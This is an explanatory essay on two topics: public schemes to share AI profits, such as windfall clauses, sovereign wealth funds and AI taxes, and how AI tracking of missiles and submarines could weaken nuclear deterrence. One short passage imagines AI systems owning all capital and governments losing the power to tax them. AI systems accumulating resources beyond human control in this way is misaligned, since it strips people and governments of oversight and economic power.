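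A windfall clause may also improve safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents a mathematical model of companies racing to build an AI that would transform the economy. In the model, if the companies sign before any of them has a clear lead, a suitable clause can make every company fully safe and raise all their expected payoffs. The clause shrinks the prize, which gives each company less reason to cut corners to win it, much as the fine did in the earlier example of two firms. But this result is theoretical, and it probably requires the serious competitors to sign.

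### Collecting on the promise

The clause would be a contract with the organisations that distribute the money, so they could sue a company that refused to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the organisations' legal fees, and even give them access to any AI that would help the company in court. They also think American law allows directors to make such a promise, because courts would judge it by its expected cost when it was made. The small payments at the 1% rate would also make the clause easier to enforce, since a company that has already paid under a contract will find it harder to deny that the contract binds it. Still, a company with trillions of dollars in profit could lobby to change the law, or fight in court for years.

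It could also try to move its profits out of reach. O'Keefe and colleagues have answers to the obvious methods:

- If the company books its profits in a subsidiary, the clause can cover the whole group's combined accounts.
- If it pays the profits out to shareholders first, it breaks the law, because it cannot distribute money that it owes.
- If it sells its AI system to a company that hasn't signed, the sale price counts as profit.

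Other gaps are harder to close. A company that keeps spending its income on research and new data centres may report little profit for years, while its owners grow rich from a rising share price. Its best researchers could also leave and found a company that has not signed a windfall clause.

From the start, investors might prefer a company that hasn't signed a windfall clause, which would put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the windfall in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on profits. This would protect the new investors, but the cost would fall on the existing owners, who have to agree to the clause.

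No AI laboratory appears to have adopted a windfall clause. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's 2019 cap on its investors' returns, which reserved anything above the cap for the company's non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. That stake may turn out to be worth a lot, but the change shows how easily a company can revise a promise that no outsider can enforce by contract.

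### Public funds in Norway and Alaska

A government that owns shares in a company doesn't need to wait for the company to keep a promise. Many countries already have a *sovereign wealth fund*, a pool of investments that belongs to the state. Norway built the best-known one from its oil income. It is worth $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, or about $400,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The government spends a few per cent of the fund each year on public services rather than paying citizens directly, and the rest stays invested for later generations.

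Alaska also saved some of its oil income, but it pays residents in cash. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill discussed below, puts the Alaskan fund at more than $89 billion and its 2025 dividend at $1,000 per person. The dividend was less than 1% of the roughly $120,000 the fund holds per resident. Alaska's politicians decide how much to pay out each year, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for the same money.

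These funds show that a democratic government can hold a fortune for decades without spending it all, but they are weaker evidence about AI. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a blog post opposing an AI fund, argues that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. One difference is that Norway's oil was fixed in the seabed and the state had a claim to it before any company drilled, whereas an AI company's value depends on researchers who can move and on continued investment.

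The state therefore has to find a way to acquire the shares. It can buy them with taxes or borrowed money, taking the same risk as any other investor. It can ask for shares in return for a subsidy, as the United States did in 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It can also tax companies in shares, or rely on companies to donate them.

### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders chose a tax. His bill, which he introduced in June 2026, would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half of their shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year. With about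 343 million people in the country, the annual payment would be

($7 trillion × 0.05) / 343 million ≈ $1,020 per person.

Most fast-growing companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell some of its shares each year to make the payments. It would still grow slightly if share prices rose by 7% a year, but if they rose by only 2%, it would shrink by about 3% a year, and the payments would shrink with it. A payment of $12,000 a year would require a fund of about $82 trillion, almost 12 times as large, so the proposed fund could not replace many people's wages. It could come closer if AI companies became far more valuable, which is most likely to happen if AI does most of the work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, see public stakes as a form of insurance because they would gain value just as governments were losing revenue from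 taxes on wages.

The senator's office says in its press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the companies, not the government, would bear any loss in their value. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If those shares halved in value, the annual payment would fall to about $510.

The bill's threshold is a worse problem, because a company whose sales pass $200 million would lose half of its equity. A company just below that level would have a strong reason to stop growing, split up or move abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their rates to avoid a jump like this. Korinek and Lockwood explain that an unexpected one-time tax on existing wealth does not discourage investment, because the investment has already happened. But they consider such a tax impractical, partly because investors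 would fear another. Under Sanders's bill, investors would know that another was coming, since new companies would owe the tax once their sales passed the threshold.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but the idea of a public stake has support in both parties. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump also favours giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*. Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to sending people cash later. The term generally means giving people assets early on.

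In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay its returns directly to citizens, The Decoder reports. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out most of the financing, though The Next Web (2026) says AI companies would provide part of the initial money. OpenAI also called for higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes related to automated labour.

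None of this obliges OpenAI to pay anything. Unlike the windfall clause, OpenAI's plan has no rates, threshold or penalty for failing to pay. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In August, OpenAI awarded grants to 14 independent projects to work on these and related ideas (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

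Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned part of a failing AI company would have more reason to rescue it. That is a reason to give a fund strict rules about bailouts, but it doesn't show that a fund is a bad idea.

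None of the 2026 proposals appears to have become law. So far, the US government's stakes in companies such as Intel have come from individual deals, and they pay no dividend to citizens.

### What each tax discourages

Taxes are the more familiar way to share gains, and they don't require the state to own anything. Korinek and Lockwood mainly study which taxes would still raise money if machines did most of the work. Taxes on wages would not, because the most a government can collect from them, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%.

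A tax on capital seems the obvious replacement, and its effect on investment depends on which part of the income it covers. The *normal return* is the minimum investors need to earn to invest, and a *rent* is anything above that. If investors would build a data centre for an 8% return and it earns 20%, taxing the other 12 points won't stop them from building it, but taxing the first 8 might. Tax officials have trouble telling the two apart. An investor who backs ten risky companies and loses everything on nine needs a very large return on the tenth, and a tax that treats this return as a rent will discourage risky investment.

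Taxing the normal return also penalises people for waiting. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or invest it at 5% a year and have $432 in 30 years. A 40% tax on the return lowers the growth rate to 3%, so they end up with $243. A 25% tax on consumption instead lets them buy $80 worth of goods now or $346 worth in 30 years, so waiting still multiplies what they can buy by 4.32, as it would without the tax.

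Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour consumption taxes if labour loses its importance while people still do most of the spending. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at a rate of *t*/(1 + *t*). For a 25% consumption tax, that rate is 20%. A consumption tax would therefore also reach people who were rich before it began, at least when they spent their money.

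Whether a consumption tax leaves poor people worse off depends on what the government does with the revenue. Suppose nine people each spend $20,000 before tax and a tenth person spends $200,000. A 25% tax raises $95,000. If the government divides this equally among all ten, each gets $9,500. The nine are then each $4,500 better off, and the tenth pays $40,500 more than he receives.

The table compares the main options. Its middle column is only a rough guide, because the people who first pay a tax often pass part of it on to others.

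| Tax on | Who probably bears it | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Normal return to capital | Owners at first, then also workers and customers if investment falls | Saving and investment |
| Rents | Owners of scarce assets or companies with little competition | Very little, if officials identify rents correctly |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, including owners | Paid work today, and declaring sales honestly |
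| Computing hardware or robots | Their owners at first, then users of AI | Building data centres and automating work |
| AI output sold to consumers | People who use AI services | Using those services |

Governments could tax AI output by charging for each token a model produces. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final consumers, perhaps through an existing value-added tax, and exempt businesses. If a hospital had to pay tax on every token, it might choose a slower or more expensive way to do the same work, leaving society with less to share. Taxing hardware has a similar disadvantage. The current American tax system can instead favor investment too much, because companies can deduct interest and often write off equipment faster than it wears out, which can amount to a subsidy for debt-financed investment. Ending that subsidy would be a more modest step than introducing a tax on computing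 power.

Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that a tax on machines that replace workers could steer inventors towards machines that help workers, which could be worthwhile when compensating the losers afterwards is costly. The tax would stop working in this way once labour had lost most of its value. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites a result that taxing AI rather than traditional capital may become the best choice once office workers are worse off than manual workers. The paper also distinguishes AI software from the hardware it runs on, because taxes on the two have different effects.

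*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys sceptics who think such taxes are difficult to define and administer. Dishwashers and spreadsheets also replace human work, and a tax on AI alone would give companies a reason to call their software something else. To reduce a particular harm, it is usually better to tax the harm itself. A tax on computing power, for example, would charge a data centre that runs on solar power as much as one that runs on gas turbines.

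### If the machines kept the money

Consumption taxes would fail if very little of what AI produced reached consumers. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an economy in which AI systems own all the capital and reinvest most of what they earn. Taxing capital would then be the only way for people to get much of this wealth, and governments would have to decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow.

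Let τ be the share of the capital that people take each year. What they have to consume after *n* years is then proportional to τ(1 − τ)^*n*. Let β be the weight people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's, and suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling is worth the same. The best τ maximises the sum over all years of

β^*n* × [ln τ + *n* ln(1 − τ)].

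Setting the derivative of this sum to zero gives

1/[τ(1 − β)] = β/[(1 − β)²(1 − τ)],

which simplifies to τ = 1 − β. If people discount the future by 4% a year, they should take 4% of the capital each year, however fast it grows. This is a tax on the whole stock. If the capital grew by 20% a year before tax, it would take about a quarter of the growth (0.04 × 1.2 / 0.2 = 24%).

The 4% figure depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. When Korinek and Lockwood assume that people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best tax rate rises to about 11% for the same growth rate. Both calculations also assume that a government could still collect the tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that governments and citizens could have lost that power by then, which is a reason to set up the tax or acquire public stakes much earlier.

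### Investment, control and people abroad

The most common objection to all these plans is that they would reduce investment. This objection is serious for Sanders's equity tax and for taxes on hardware, but much weaker for taxes on rents or final consumption. O'Keefe and colleagues add that less investment isn't always bad when some of the harm from innovation falls on others. That is a fair reply to someone who wants AI development to go as fast as possible, but it won't satisfy a country that expects AI to pay for its pensions.

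Public ownership also gives the state power over the companies. Critics of Sanders's plan worry about government influence over the technology sector, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. His fund would have a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that could use its votes to block company decisions it considered bad for the country. A president who wanted to make an AI company drop its limits on surveillance could try to do so through the commission instead of the courts.

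The fund could avoid this by holding shares without votes, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for the windfall clause. But Sanders also wants the public to have a say in how the companies behave, and shares without votes wouldn't provide that. Another option is to give the shares directly to citizens, which Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital. This would spread the votes widely, though people who needed money might soon sell their shares to wealthier people unless the law forbade it.

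Even without voting rights, a government that depended on AI dividends might hesitate to enforce pollution or safety rules that would reduce them. Citizens could have mixed feelings too. The New Republic points out that the public would own a "profitable, but toxic, asset", since the companies' success depends partly on unpopular data centres and on replacing workers. A fund that owned thousands of companies around the world would depend much less on a few AI firms, and OpenAI's proposal includes assets from the broader economy. But such a fund would also provide weaker insurance, because it would gain less if AI companies took most of the world's income.

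These proposals won't help people in countries without large AI companies if each government shares the gains only with its own citizens. A windfall clause could reach them, because a company can promise money to people in any country. If the $488 billion in the example were divided equally among the roughly 10 billion people expected in 2060, each would get about $49. That would mean little to most Americans, but it is about 16 days' income for someone living on $3 a day.

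Poorer countries can also raise money themselves by taxing what their residents spend on AI services, even if the provider is abroad. Some richer countries, including France and the United Kingdom, already tax the local revenue of large digital companies, although they designed those taxes for search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. But local customers can end up paying much of such a tax. A Kenyan tax on chatbot subscriptions would give Kenya's government some revenue, but if the provider raised its prices to cover the tax, Kenyans would bear it rather than the company's shareholders.

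## Finding hidden missiles and submarines

A nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI has to worry that a rival will use the technology to find its hidden missiles and submarines. These weapons are a large part of the reason nuclear powers don't attack each other, so an AI system that helped to locate them could make nuclear war more likely even if it weren't connected to any launcher.

### Why hidden weapons discourage attack

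A government that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack might be tempted to try, especially if it believed the rival was about to attack. The temptation mostly disappears if a few of the rival's weapons would survive and destroy the attacker's cities. Nuclear deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after such an attack. *Strategic stability* exists when no nuclear-armed state would gain by striking first, even in a crisis.

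The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, describes three ways to help weapons survive an attack. *Hardening* means putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers, *concealment* means moving and hiding them, and *redundancy* means having so many weapons of different kinds that an attacker will miss some. The United States has missiles in silos, bombers, and submarines that stay underwater for months. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks.

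In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether AI could defeat these protections. They explained their argument that November in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. A state could take away a rival's second strike by destroying every weapon at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or building missile defences that stop any surviving missiles. To destroy every weapon, an attacker has to find them all, and AI that analyses sensor data might help.

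### What faster analysis does to a search

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile truck and then loses sight of it. If the truck can travel at speed *v* in any direction, then after time *t* it is somewhere in a circle with an area of

*A* = π(*vt*)².

At 60 km/h, the truck could be anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometres an hour after it was sighted, but within only about 79 square kilometres after five minutes. The area grows with the square of the time, so cutting the time by a factor of 12 cuts the area by a factor of 144. Trucks keep mostly to roads, which makes the search easier in both cases.

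An attacker could get better at tracking missile trucks without launching a new satellite. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. If software could find a truck in a picture within five minutes instead of the hour a person would need, the same camera would be much more useful for tracking. Software could also combine faint clues from several kinds of sensor, or learn where the trucks usually go.

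But the truck keeps moving while the attacker decides what to do and while the weapon is in flight. A land-based missile takes up to about half an hour to travel between the United States and Russia or China. If the decision and the flight add 25 minutes, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 22,700 square kilometres when the analysis takes an hour, and 2,800 when it takes five minutes. The faster software therefore shrinks the area eightfold rather than 144-fold. Geist and Lohn (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the RAND Corporation. They found that even with sophisticated tracking, an attacker would need to base its weapons very close to the launchers.

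The software also has to tell missile trucks from ordinary traffic. Suppose a region contains 100 missile trucks and 99,900 other trucks, and the software recognises 99% of the missile trucks but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 99 missile trucks and 999 ordinary ones, so only 9% of its alerts will be correct. A defender can lower that share further by building decoys. The same base-rate problem limits searches for anonymous authors.

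### The case for growing vulnerability

*Counterforce* attacks aim at an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that such attacks are becoming more feasible because technology is making arsenals harder to hide and protect. By their figures, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. They also argued that mobile missiles were becoming easier to find. The American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but the United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster.

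Lieber and Press concluded from this that further nuclear cuts could make a disarming strike more tempting, a view that many supporters of arms control dislike. If two countries agree to cut their nuclear weapons while their sensors and conventional weapons keep improving, each has fewer targets to destroy in such a strike. Lieber and Press wanted the United States to avoid reductions and improve its counterforce weapons, partly because these could protect Americans if deterrence failed.

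The silo figures are the strongest part of the argument, but they have little to do with AI because they reflect better missile guidance. Even with a 90% chance of destroying each silo, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 of 200 silos intact, so an attacker would have to use several warheads on each. The argument is weakest on submarines. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019) objected in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking that American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

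Lieber and Press say that for periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at trailing them between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean, while American submarines could sail straight into the Atlantic and Pacific. This history shows that one country's submarines can be easy to find for years while its rival's stay hidden, but it doesn't show that all submarines are becoming easier to find.

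Geist and Lohn concentrated on AI. RAND held three workshops in 2017 for nuclear specialists and AI researchers, and the participants fell into three loose camps:

- "Complacents" thought that the data were too poor, and the decoys too good, for even advanced AI to find enough launchers.
- "Alarmists" thought that AI might succeed, or that rivals would at least believe it had.
- "Subversionists" thought that the outcome would depend on how easily an opponent could trick the system.

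In one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included an expert on software that generates realistic fakes, disagreed because it thought states could use such fakes to hide their launchers.

AI has improved a lot since those workshops, which weakens the Complacents' view that the software will never be good enough. Their other point is unaffected, because better software can't recover information that the sensors never collected. The trickery the Subversionists had in mind also remains possible, and the software that creates fakes has improved too.

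### Why the ocean still hides submarines

Submarines are the hardest targets for AI to find. Radar works well against ships and aircraft, but seawater blocks it almost completely, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Only low-pitched sounds travel far underwater, and the sea distorts them. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, commercial shipping is making them noisier, and engineers keep making submarines quieter. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to hear that they have sometimes collided with each other.

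Optimists about detection expect AI to filter out the noise and combine sound with other weak signs, such as disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field or faint wave patterns. Fleets of underwater drones could also carry sensors to places where navies can't easily listen now. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, writes that AI, sensor networks and autonomous craft are changing the hunt for submarines.

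Two technical assessments are much more sceptical about how far this will go. Stefanick (2025) argues that the technology for finding a rival's submarines can also protect one's own, and that protection will very probably improve faster than the threat. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years. In a later study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Only using AI to process *passive sonar*, which listens without sending out sound, offered a real improvement, and Sanchez thought it would be gradual. He found no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find today.

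A country with noisy submarines, or with only a few at sea, may not have a secure force to begin with. Russia and China keep their submarines mostly in waters near home, where their own sensors and ships can help protect them. That probably makes the submarines safer, but a rival also knows roughly where to look.

Countries can also hide weapons cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, driving at night or under cloud, and playing recordings of submarines into the sea. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist now argues that AI could help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine". If he is right, a defender only has to create enough doubt about what its rival's sensors have detected, even if the rival has better AI.

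### The need for near-perfect success

An attacker has to consider the chance of destroying every weapon, which can be much lower than the chance of destroying any one. If a country has ten launchers and an attacker destroys each with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are lost is *q*¹⁰. The table also shows the result for 100 launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that all 10 are lost | Chance that all 100 are lost |
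|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

A 90% success rate against each of ten launchers leaves a 65% chance that at least one survives. Even a 99% rate is not enough against a large arsenal. Attacking submarines requires a still higher rate, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

The assumption of independence matters a good deal. If one unknown factor decided the outcome for every launcher, such as whether the attacker's software could recognise a new kind of decoy, a 0.9 chance against each launcher would mean a 90% chance of destroying all ten and a 10% chance of destroying none. The attacker can't run a trial to find out which outcome to expect. Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even a president who believed them would have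 to risk the country on an untested plan.

Missile defence would make a disarming strike somewhat easier, because it might stop the few missiles left after a first strike even if it couldn't stop an intact arsenal. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think such defences would fail against a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack, because the attacker can add missiles and decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. In the example with ten launchers, suppose each carries one missile, the side striking first destroys each launcher with probability 0.9, and its defences stop each missile launched in response with probability 0.5. Each of the ten missiles then has a 5% chance of getting through, and the chance that none does rises from 35% to 60%. This helps explain why Russia and China object to American defences even when the stated purpose is to stop North Korea.

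Some strategists think a first strike need not destroy every enemy weapon to be worthwhile. Under the theory of mutually assured destruction, which most academics favour, destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be pointless because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. According to Winter-Levy, American policy has long been based instead on *damage limitation*, the idea that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. A government that accepts this might strike with far from perfect tracking if it thought war was coming anyway. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the opposing argument that even a small chance of losing a city is enough to deter anyone, so a vulnerable arsenal still has a large deterrent effect. Whether a leader would strike therefore depends partly on how much damage they would accept, which sensor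 data cannot show.

There is some evidence of restraint. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one and did not use them to disarm its rival. But American leaders had few bombs in those years and did not face a rival that could soon strike American cities.

The sceptics' case is weakest if AI improves suddenly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s, because AI would make the necessary hardware much cheaper. Cost is one of the obstacles, since covering even part of an ocean would take a huge number of drones. But a rival would have time to notice the factories and drones, and to respond. Winter-Levy sees more danger in a breakthrough in software for analysing existing data, which a rival might not notice at all. He and Lalwani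 still expect testing, bureaucracy and political caution to slow its use, but they accept that very fast progress could create dangerous periods before the other side adapts.

### How fear changes the decision to strike

An attacker would need to be almost certain of success, but a country that fears attack may react to a much smaller doubt. Suppose a crisis breaks out between two nuclear powers. Striking first would cost a government 40, on some scale that combines deaths, destruction and lost power. Being struck first would cost it 100, and avoiding war would cost nothing. If the government thinks the chance of attack is *p*, waiting has an expected cost of 100*p*. Striking first is the cheaper choice when

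100*p* > 40, so when *p* > 40%.

If better tracking makes retaliation less likely and reduces the harm from striking first to 10, the threshold falls to 10%. A government that thought an attack was 15% likely would have waited before the improvement but would now strike, even though its opinion of its rival had not changed. If both sides had secure weapons, the harm from striking first might be 95, and a government would need to be nearly sure of an attack for striking to make sense.

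Doubt about the tracking system raises the threshold again. If a strike leads to a loss of 10 when the tracking works and 100 when it fails, and the government thinks the tracking has a 20% chance of failing, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28, so the threshold is 28%. This is why decoys can prevent a war even if they fool the attacker only some of the time.

The example treats the chance of attack as fixed, but each side's fear affects the other's. If country A improves its tracking, its rival B has more reason to expect an attack in a crisis. B might then prepare to fire while it still can. A will see those preparations and raise its own estimate of the danger. Both governments may become more likely to strike even if they prefer peace. No leader reduces nuclear war to a number between 0 and 100, and moral horror keeps some from considering a first strike at all. The example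 can show how better tracking adds to the pressure to strike first, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of war.

B's fear can start this process even if A's system barely works. Geist and Lohn write that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that already works. They add that the riskiest time is probably just after AI makes something new possible, when neither side knows how reliable it is. In their example, the United States wants to track a minor nuclear power's mobile missiles, and Russia and China fear that the same technology could mature into a threat to them. American officials could truthfully say that they have no plan to attack either country, but Russia and China could not safely rely on that.

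Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also emphasises uncertainty and states' confidence in their capabilities. He points out that the risks of AI could instead make leaders more cautious about using it. That seems plausible for a government deciding whether to trust its own system, but a rival that feels exposed can't count on that caution and may still react.

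### More warheads, wider dispersal and faster launch

A country that fears for its weapons can build more of them. If it has ten launchers and a 90% chance of losing each, it has a 35% chance of losing them all. If the chance of losing each rises to 99%, it needs about 105 launchers to keep the chance of losing them all at 35%. The attacker may then want better tracking and more warheads, in which case both countries spend heavily and end up about as safe as before. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned that such build-ups could go beyond what prudent national security requires. It also reported that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles.

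China has the world's fastest-growing nuclear arsenal, with more than 600 operational warheads, according to *Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026). That fits the theory, but it isn't good evidence that AI caused the growth. China also worries about American missile defences and conventional weapons, and President Xi Jinping may want a larger arsenal for status or for leverage over Taiwan.

Some other responses are cheaper but increase the risk of an accident. A country can spread its launchers over a wider area, drive them faster, or send fewer radio messages that a rival might intercept. Winter-Levy warns that faster trucks are more likely to crash, and a commander who hears less from headquarters is less likely to learn that a crisis has ended. A government might also let lower-ranking officers, or in an extreme case a machine, order a launch if its leaders are killed.

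A country can also adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, so that the attacker would hit empty silos. This lets it retaliate without having to hide its missiles, but its leaders may have only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. Geist and Lohn think Russia moved towards launch on warning partly because it lost confidence in its mobile missiles. Around 2000, Russia had expected those missiles to keep its forces safe and had planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. It later invested in a new large missile, the Sarmat, whose silo would be unlikely to survive an attack without its own defences. It also developed a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that is meant to reach the American coast whatever happens to Russia's other forces. Russia was also worried about American missile defence and precision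 weapons, so AI is at most part of the explanation.

Lieber and Press accept that improving American counterforce weapons may provoke these reactions. But they argue that the United States will keep improving its sensors and precise weapons anyway, because it needs them for conventional war, so restraint would bring little benefit. A player in the earlier matrix reasons the same way, adopting because the rival will adopt whatever happens. This argument may be right about sensors in general, which no large army would give up, but it is less convincing about where a country stations its weapons. An attacker would need to be close to mobile launchers, so Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to attacking them a certain distance away. Inspectors could check a missile's location much more easily than the quality of an algorithm. By contrast, a promise to keep humans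 in control of nuclear launches would not limit tracking.

AI could also make the nuclear balance safer. More reliable warning sensors would make false alarms less likely, and better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. Geist and Lohn hope that countries could then feel safe with fewer weapons, but only if rivals have similar access to the technology and benign intentions. This limits the benefit, because countries that already trust each other that much have little need for AI's help.

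### Threatening to sabotage an AI project

If a large lead in AI could let one country disarm another, the weaker country might act before that happens. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect that states would take high-risk steps to preserve their ability to strike if advanced AI threatened it, such as attacking the project developing that AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

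In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed turning this danger into a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. Under their proposal, no state would make an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligent AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. According to Perry World House's summary of the argument, a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create openings for a disarming strike, and great powers could avoid the resulting instability through a calibrated threat of sabotage.

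The proposal has a clear advantage over nuclear deterrence because disabling a data centre would kill far fewer people than destroying a city. Large data centres are also easy to find, since they don't move and need huge power supplies. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states can already sabotage each other's projects, so agreeing on what would provoke an attack would be better than leaving everyone guessing.

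An important difference from nuclear weapons, however, is that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. It therefore needs to know how close the rival is, which may be hard to find out. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a better algorithm can be hard to detect because it can run in the same buildings as the old one. Winter-Levy's worry about unnoticed improvements in intelligence software applies here too. Without good information, a nervous government might attack an ordinary commercial project, or wait until the advanced system was already finished.

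Having several possible targets can protect AI projects as well as missile launchers. If a company could continue its work at any one of five sites, and a saboteur had an independent 80% chance of disabling each, the saboteur would disable all five only 33% of the time. A company can also keep copies of a trained model elsewhere, so destroying a building may only delay the work. Winter-Levy points out that cyberattacks on nuclear command systems are similarly difficult. The attacker can't test its software on the real target, and if the other side discovers the intrusion, it may fear that a first strike has begun. A government could make the same mistake if it found foreign software in a data centre that its armed forces also used.

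Other critics doubt that AI would bring the kind of dominance the proposal is meant to prevent. If Geist is right that AI will help defenders deceive their enemies, an AI leader won't gain the ability to disarm its rivals in a first strike, and they will have less reason to attack its data centres. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that nuclear-armed states have often refused to give way to opponents with stronger economies and better technology. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but can't make it do much against its will. The leader in AI would also be limited in what it could demand from a rival that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

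These doubts don't entirely remove the danger, because a government would act on what it believed about its rival's AI. Lalwani recommends that officials be careful about describing advanced AI as a wonder weapon that their country has to build first. Even if such claims are wrong, they could persuade a rival to build more warheads or attack a data centre. A rival that believed an AI project would soon expose all its missiles might see bombing the data centre as the smaller risk, even if it led to war.

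## Automated launch threats and machine advice in a nuclear crisis

A country that fears a disarming strike might set up a machine to order retaliation, so that killing its leaders would not prevent a response. An aggressor could use the same kind of machine to deter other countries from intervening while it seized a neighbour's territory. Armed forces are more interested in using AI to interpret warnings and suggest options, with people still deciding whether to launch. Automated launch and AI advice can each make war more likely even if the systems make no mistakes.

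### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if the rest of NATO comes to help. If NATO comes anyway, Russia must either accept defeat in Estonia or start a nuclear war with countries that can retaliate. Defeat would harm Russia far less, so a sensible leader would not carry out the threat, and NATO could ignore it. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a threat fails because everyone can see that the person making it would be better off not carrying it out.

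A threat can work even if the target thinks an attack is unlikely. If a NATO government values helping Estonia at 1 and avoiding a nuclear attack at 100, it should help only while it thinks the chance of attack is below 1%. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a state could use this by making a "threat that leaves something to chance". A climber roped to a companion can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. States can similarly raise the risk of an attack by putting missiles on high alert or letting junior officers launch them. But a person still has to choose to fire, unless something malfunctions.

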